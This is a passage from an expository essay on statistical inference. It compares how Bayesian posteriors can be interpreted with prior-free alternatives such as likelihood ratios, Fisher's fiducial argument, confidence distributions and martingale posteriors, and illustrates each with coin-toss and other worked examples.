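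Another solution is to read the posterior as a distribution for the parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth. That value does exist, but Bayes' theorem is not designed to give a distribution for it, and the posterior's width can be wrong. When a clerk entered every throw twice, the 95% credible intervals contained the closest value only 83% of the time.

De Finetti's theorem offers a third reading, in which θ is just the long-run share of heads. Suppose someone picks one of the two coins at random before each throw. The throws are then exchangeable, the long-run share is 0.7, and the posterior is a sensible distribution for that share even though neither coin lands heads 70% of the time. The reading fails if the first half of the throws comes from one coin and the second half from the other, because the order then matters. It is also less useful for measurements such as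 heights. Judging their order irrelevant implies that they behave like independent draws from some unknown distribution, but not that this distribution is normal.

Gelman prefers to give up the idea that a posterior measures the probability that a model is true. In a 2013 article, he and Cosma Shalizi argued that successful Bayesian practice consists largely of working out what a model implies and testing those implications against data. He still referred readers to that article in *Bayesian inference is not what you think it is!* (2025). In this approach, the analyst uses the posterior as usual within a model, then simulates new data from the fitted model to see whether they resemble the real data.

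For example, suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row and then tails ten times in a row. With a flat prior, the posterior is Beta(11, 11) and the 95% credible interval for θ is about 0.30 to 0.70, neither of which looks odd. But under the model, all 184,756 orders of ten heads and ten tails are equally probable, and only two of them have a single switch. The data fit a coin with a constant chance of heads very poorly, and an analyst who notices this would change the model. *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) defends this flexibility, describing a probability model as "a tool for learning."

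Lindley disagrees about how such a check works, arguing that we reject a model only when we have a better one to compare it with. Someone who sees long runs can think of reasons why one throw might affect the next, and then give that possibility a probability. If heads had come only on prime-numbered throws, Lindley thinks we would find no reason for it and would accept that something extraordinary had happened.

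Mayo (2016), in *Gelman at the PSA*, welcomes Gelman's arguments against treating inference as assigning probabilities to hypotheses. But she had asked earlier how anyone can test a prior without knowing what it represents. If a prior describes someone's knowledge, data can show that the person was mistaken, but not that the prior misdescribes what they thought they knew. Gelman and Robert answer that analysts need not believe their priors, any more than medical statisticians believe that their regression models are literally true. An analyst who takes this view cannot use Lindley's justification, which concerned the coherence of a person's actual beliefs. The case for the posterior then depends on whether its predictions pass the checks, which is close to Mayo's own standard.

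## Can one report a distribution without choosing a prior?

The main objection to posteriors is the prior, so some statisticians have looked for a way to report more than a point estimate without using a prior. The main proposals are to report the likelihood curve itself, Fisher's fiducial argument, confidence distributions, and martingale posteriors, which replace the prior with a rule for predicting the next observation.

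### Likelihood ratios as evidence

In his 1972 book *Likelihood*, A. W. F. Edwards proposed reporting the whole likelihood curve and comparing parameter values by the ratio of their likelihoods. Richard Royall developed the same view in *Statistical Evidence* (1997). The method needs only the statistical model and the data. After 7 heads in 10 throws, the likelihood of 0.7 is 2.28 times that of 0.5, and this ratio measures how strongly the throws favour 0.7 over 0.5.

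Royall illustrated the strength of a likelihood ratio with an urn that holds either only white balls or equal numbers of white and black ones. If we draw balls and put each one back, every white ball doubles the ratio in favour of the all-white urn. Three in a row give a ratio of 8, which Royall called fairly strong evidence, and five give 32, which he called strong. The coin's ratio of 2.28 is only slightly stronger evidence than one white ball, which gives a ratio of 2. For the coin, values of θ from 0.38 to 0.92 have at least an eighth of the highest likelihood.

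A likelihood ratio rarely favors a wrong value strongly over the true one. If the coin is fair, the ratio of 0.7 to 0.5 averages 1 over all possible samples, so it can reach 8 in at most one sample in eight. In ten throws, the ratio reaches 8 only with nine or more heads, which a fair coin gives about 1% of the time. The limit of one in eight holds even if the analyst recalculates after every throw and stops as soon as the ratio reaches 8. But it applies only to a rival value chosen in advance. If the analyst always compares 0.5 with whichever value fits best so far, the ratio is certain to pass 8 eventually.

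A claim with a high likelihood ratio can still be improbable. Identifying five cups of tea correctly favours talent over guessing, but if talent is rare, the student is probably still a guesser. Royall accepted this. He thought that the strength of the evidence, what to believe and what to do are separate questions, and that the ratio measures only the strength of the evidence.

The method also does not give a likelihood for a claim about a range of values, such as the claim that the coin favours heads. The probability of 7 heads given only that θ is above 0.5 is undefined until we specify how probable each value above 0.5 is. In the simplified example with five possible coins, the two that favour heads have likelihoods of 0.267 and 0.057. Depending on how we weight them, the claim has between 0.49 and 2.28 times the likelihood of a fair coin. Adding the two likelihoods gives 0.324, which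 is not the probability of anything and would grow if we listed more coins that favour heads. On the full likelihood curve, the share of the area above θ = 0.5 depends on the scale used for θ. That share equals the posterior probability under a prior that is flat on that scale, so adding up likelihoods amounts to choosing a prior.

Parameters that are not of interest cause similar trouble. One common way to remove them is to set each to its best-fitting value. In the example with 1,000 blood samples measured twice each, where the true error variance is 4, this typically makes the likelihood of a variance of 2 about 10⁸⁴ times that of 4.

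### Fisher's fiducial argument

In 1930 Fisher thought he had found a way to give a probability for the parameter without a flat prior. *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument* (Zabell, 1992) traces the idea to E. J. Maskell, a biologist who worked with Fisher at the Rothamsted research station in the 1920s. Maskell noticed that the usual test of a mean could be turned into limits for the mean. Fisher later illustrated this with Charles Darwin's comparison of 15 pairs of plants, one of each pair cross-fertilised and the other self-fertilised. The average difference in height was 20.93 eighths of an inch, with a standard error of 9.75. The 5% cutoff for samples of this size is 2.145, and adding and subtracting 2.145 standard errors from the average gives limits of 0.03 and 41.83.

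The argument is simplest for a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. Suppose 15 measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, have an average of 0.06. The standard error is 1/√15, or about 0.258.

1. Whatever the true mean μ is, the sample average falls below μ + 0.425 in 95% of samples, because 0.425 is 1.645 standard errors.
2. Rearranging, μ is above the sample average minus 0.425 in 95% of samples.
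3. The sample average is 0.06, so μ has a 95% probability of being above −0.365.

Repeating the steps for every percentage gives a distribution for μ, which is normal with mean 0.06 and standard deviation 0.258. Fisher called it the fiducial distribution. The first two steps are sound, but the third is disputed because it applies a frequency over all samples to the one sample observed.

Zabell shows that in 1930 Fisher read fiducial probability as a frequency over samples, much as Neyman later read confidence intervals. Fisher's example was a correlation of 0.99 in a sample of four pairs, which gives a fiducial probability of 5% that the true correlation is below 0.765. He compared this with drawing populations at random and keeping only the samples with a correlation of exactly 0.99, where he said 10% of the true correlations might be below 0.765. He saw no contradiction, since the two percentages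 describe different collections of samples. But someone who has just observed 0.99 would want to know about samples with that correlation, which the 5% does not describe.

Fisher later wanted the probability to apply to the observed sample. In 1956 he argued that it does if nobody can recognise a subset of samples in which the frequency is different. In 1963 Robert Buehler and Alan Feddersen found such a subset in a problem where Fisher thought there was none.

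A simpler version of Buehler and Feddersen's example uses two measurements from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both unknown. The two fall on opposite sides of the mean in half of all samples, so the fiducial probability that the mean lies between them is 1/2. Now suppose that one measurement is negative and the other positive. If the true mean is above zero, the negative measurement is below it, so the pair surrounds the mean whenever the positive measurement exceeds it. A measurement known to be positive exceeds a positive mean more than half of the time. This happens 59% of the time if the mean equals one standard deviation, and more often if the mean is closer to zero. The same reasoning works for a negative mean. Therefore, among samples with one negative and one positive measurement, the pair always surrounds the mean with a frequency above 1/2, and we can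 tell from the data whether a sample is of this kind. The excess over 1/2 approaches zero as the mean moves far from zero, but in Buehler and Feddersen's subset it stays above a fixed amount.

With a known standard deviation, the fiducial distribution of a single mean is the same as the posterior from a flat prior. Lindley proved in 1958 that a fiducial distribution is a Bayesian posterior only if the parameter can be rescaled so that changing it just shifts the data, as changing a mean does. In other problems, if you use Bayes' theorem to update a fiducial distribution with new data, the result depends on which data came first. The fiducial argument also fails for several means. For 100 gene effects, the fiducial distribution is the flat-prior posterior, which overstated the sum of their squares by 200 on average.

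### Confidence distributions

A confidence distribution is Fisher's curve without the claim that it gives probabilities for μ. Thornton and Xie define it as a distribution over the parameter's possible values for each sample that, over repeated samples, gives correct confidence intervals at every level. It is built from a statistical model and a procedure for making confidence intervals or tests, and the resulting curve contains all the intervals.

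Thornton and Xie use the example above, with 15 measurements averaging 0.06. For each number c, we can calculate the p-value for the hypothesis that μ is at most c. Plotting these p-values against c gives the cumulative curve of a normal distribution with mean 0.06 and standard deviation 0.258. The posterior from a flat prior has exactly the same cumulative curve.

| Taken from the curve | As a flat-prior posterior | As a confidence distribution |
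|---|---|---|
| −0.45 to 0.57 | μ is in this range with probability 0.95 | A procedure that captures μ in 95% of samples gave this range |
| 0.41 of the area is below zero | μ is below zero with probability 0.41 | If μ were zero, 41% of samples would have an average of 0.06 or more |

A Bayesian can use the 0.41 to calculate an expected loss or to set betting odds. The confidence reading doesn't justify either use, because under that reading 0.41 describes samples that would arise if μ were 0. The confidence reading does guarantee correct coverage whatever μ is. The flat-prior posterior also has correct coverage here, but a flat prior doesn't guarantee it in general. Thornton and Xie describe the curve as an estimate in the form of a whole distribution, and say that it need not be a probability statement about the parameter.

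They also ask why a calibrated curve should not express uncertainty about μ if a subjective prior can. It can for someone who knows nothing else about μ. But suppose the true means in earlier studies of similar quantities centre on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Using that distribution as a prior lowers the probability that μ is above zero from 0.59 to 0.53. Anyone who still bets at 0.59 is ignoring those studies, as someone with a flat prior would be.

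The coverage guarantee also fails if we treat the curve as an ordinary distribution and derive other quantities from it. Suppose we want to know how far μ is from zero in either direction. Folding the curve at zero gives a distribution for that distance, with 95% of its area above 0.017. This method gives a lower limit above zero for every possible sample, so if μ is exactly zero, the 95% limit is always wrong. Each new question needs its own curve, as in the satellite example, where the false confidence theorem also applied to these curves.

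For the coin, there is no single exact curve, because the number of heads is a whole number. The confidence that the coin favours heads is 0.828 if we count results at least as extreme as 7 heads, and 0.945 if we count only more extreme results. The average of these two values is 0.887, the same as the posterior probability from a flat prior.

### Simulating the data that nobody has seen

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, start from the idea that a parameter is uncertain only because some observations are missing. If we could see every toss of a coin, including all future ones, we would know its long-run share of heads. They therefore put a distribution on the missing observations instead of on the parameter, which requires a rule for predicting the next observation, as a probability, from the data so far.

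Suppose we predict a coin's throws with Laplace's rule of succession, so after 7 heads in 10 throws the next throw lands heads with probability 8/12. A computer draws a throw with that probability and adds it to the data. If it is a head, the next probability is 9/13, and if it is a tail, 8/13. After several thousand simulated throws the share of heads hardly changes, and the computer records it. It then goes back to the ten real throws and starts again. The distribution of the recorded shares is the martingale posterior, which here is Beta(8, 4), the same as the posterior from a flat prior.

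That agreement is general. In 1949 the American mathematician Joseph Doob proved a theorem implying that simulating future data from a Bayesian's predictions recovers that Bayesian's posterior. Fong and colleagues illustrate this with a normal prior and ten measurements from a normal distribution. In each run they added 1,000 simulated measurements to the data, and the runs together gave almost exactly the posterior from Bayes' theorem, which has mean 1.84 and standard deviation 0.30.

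They then allow other prediction rules, as long as the current prediction equals the probability-weighted average of the possible next predictions. Laplace's rule meets this condition, since 9/13 with probability 2/3 and 8/13 with probability 1/3 average to 2/3. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The condition ensures that the simulated predictions converge and that their average stays equal to the current prediction.

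The method can be much faster than standard Bayesian computation. For the speeds of 82 galaxies, Fong and colleagues simulated 1,000 possible shapes of the distribution in about 2 seconds, while a standard Bayesian model took 25 seconds. The answers differed somewhat, as their method tended to find four peaks and the Bayesian model five.

### Is the prediction rule a prior in another form?

For the coin, everyone accepts the same likelihood, so two analysts can differ only in their prior or their prediction rule. Each rule in this table gives the chance that the next throw lands heads after h heads in n throws.

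| Prediction rule | Prior with the same result | Distribution after 7 heads in 10 | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| h/n | Flat in the log-odds | Beta(7, 3) | 0.91 |
| (h + ½)/(n + 1) | Jeffreys | Beta(7.5, 3.5) | 0.90 |
| (h + 1)/(n + 2) | Flat in θ | Beta(8, 4) | 0.89 |
| (h + 20)/(n + 40) | Beta(20, 20) | Beta(27, 23) | 0.72 |

The numbers added to h and n are the prior's pseudo-counts. Polson and Zantedeschi make the same point about rules that move the predicted chance part of the way towards each new result. If the moves shrink in the right way, the rule is equivalent to a Beta prior, and the size of the early moves determines the prior's strength.

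The rule h/n can produce a distribution with no spread, although it looks the most neutral because it uses only the observed share. After three heads in three throws, it predicts heads with certainty on every later throw, so every simulation ends at θ = 1. The rule is the simplest case of the Bayesian bootstrap, which Rubin introduced in 1981. For continuous measurements, as Fong and colleagues point out, the Bayesian bootstrap gives no probability to values that have not already occurred.

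Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, explain when a rule contains a prior in this exact sense. The rule must ignore the order of the past data and give the next two results the same probability in either order. Its predictions are then exchangeable, and by de Finetti's theorem exactly one prior produces them, so an analyst who chooses such a rule has implicitly chosen a prior.

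Martingale posteriors also allow rules that depend on the order of the data, and some of these match no prior. Suppose the predicted chance of heads starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after each head and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each tail. This rule meets the martingale condition. After seven heads followed by three tails, it predicts heads with probability 0.55, but with the tails first, it predicts heads with probability 0.70. Each simulation ends in an endless run of heads or of tails, because the predictions can settle only at 0 or 1. With the heads first, the martingale posterior gives probability 0.55 to a coin that essentially always lands heads and 0.45 to one that essentially always lands tails, although the ten real throws included both. No one would use this rule, but it shows how little the martingale condition guarantees. Polson and Zantedeschi prove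 that the condition alone fixes only the mean of the distribution, and note that most rules used in practice specify much more.

Battiston and Cappello (2025), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, loosen the condition further by letting the expected prediction drift at each step, provided that the total drift is finite. This admits some common machine learning methods. The simulated predictions settle on a random limit, and Battiston and Cappello identify the distribution of that limit before any data as the counterpart of the prior. So if a rule makes predictions before the first observation, an analyst can run the simulation with no data to see what the rule assumes about the parameter.

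*Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) uses "prior-free" to mean only that no one specifies an explicit prior on the parameters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) describes the prior as implicit in the predictions.

Fong and colleagues argue that choosing a prediction rule is no more subjective than choosing a likelihood. Their argument is strongest when the parameters have no physical meaning, because a prediction about the next observation is then easier to judge and check than a prior on the parameters. In the coin example, choosing the prediction rule is the same as choosing the prior.

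### When the prediction rule is wrong

The rule also determines how wide the distribution is. When Fong and colleagues simulated from an existing rule for estimating the shape of a distribution, the results had too little spread, so they nearly doubled its step sizes. *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes* (2025) combines two kinds of rule, and its results depend crucially on a setting that balances them.

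Wang, Fong and Frazier (2026), in *Bagged Martingale Posteriors*, measured the effect of a wrong rule by estimating a population mean with a rule that drew future observations with half the correct variance. In large samples, the resulting 95% intervals should contain the true mean about 83% of the time. In their simulations, the intervals did so 77% to 86% of the time. With the correct variance, the intervals contain the true mean about 95% of the time in large samples.

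Another test of the martingale method used a regression with 250 observations and 200 coefficients, 50 of them nonzero. The method's rule assumed that the noise was the same for every observation, but in the simulated data it was larger for some. Its 95% intervals contained the nonzero coefficients 78.5% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian posterior with a normal prior and the same noise assumption did about as badly, at 78.7%. The martingale method still depended on a prior, because it took its starting estimate from the same normal prior.

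Their remedy is to draw many new datasets at random from the real one, with replacement, and to start some of the simulations from each. The spread of the results then includes variation between samples as well as between simulated futures. In the regression, this raised coverage of the nonzero coefficients to 92.4% but made the intervals almost four times as long. When the assumption about the noise was correct, the intervals also became almost four times as long, but coverage rose only from 90.5% to 91.4%.
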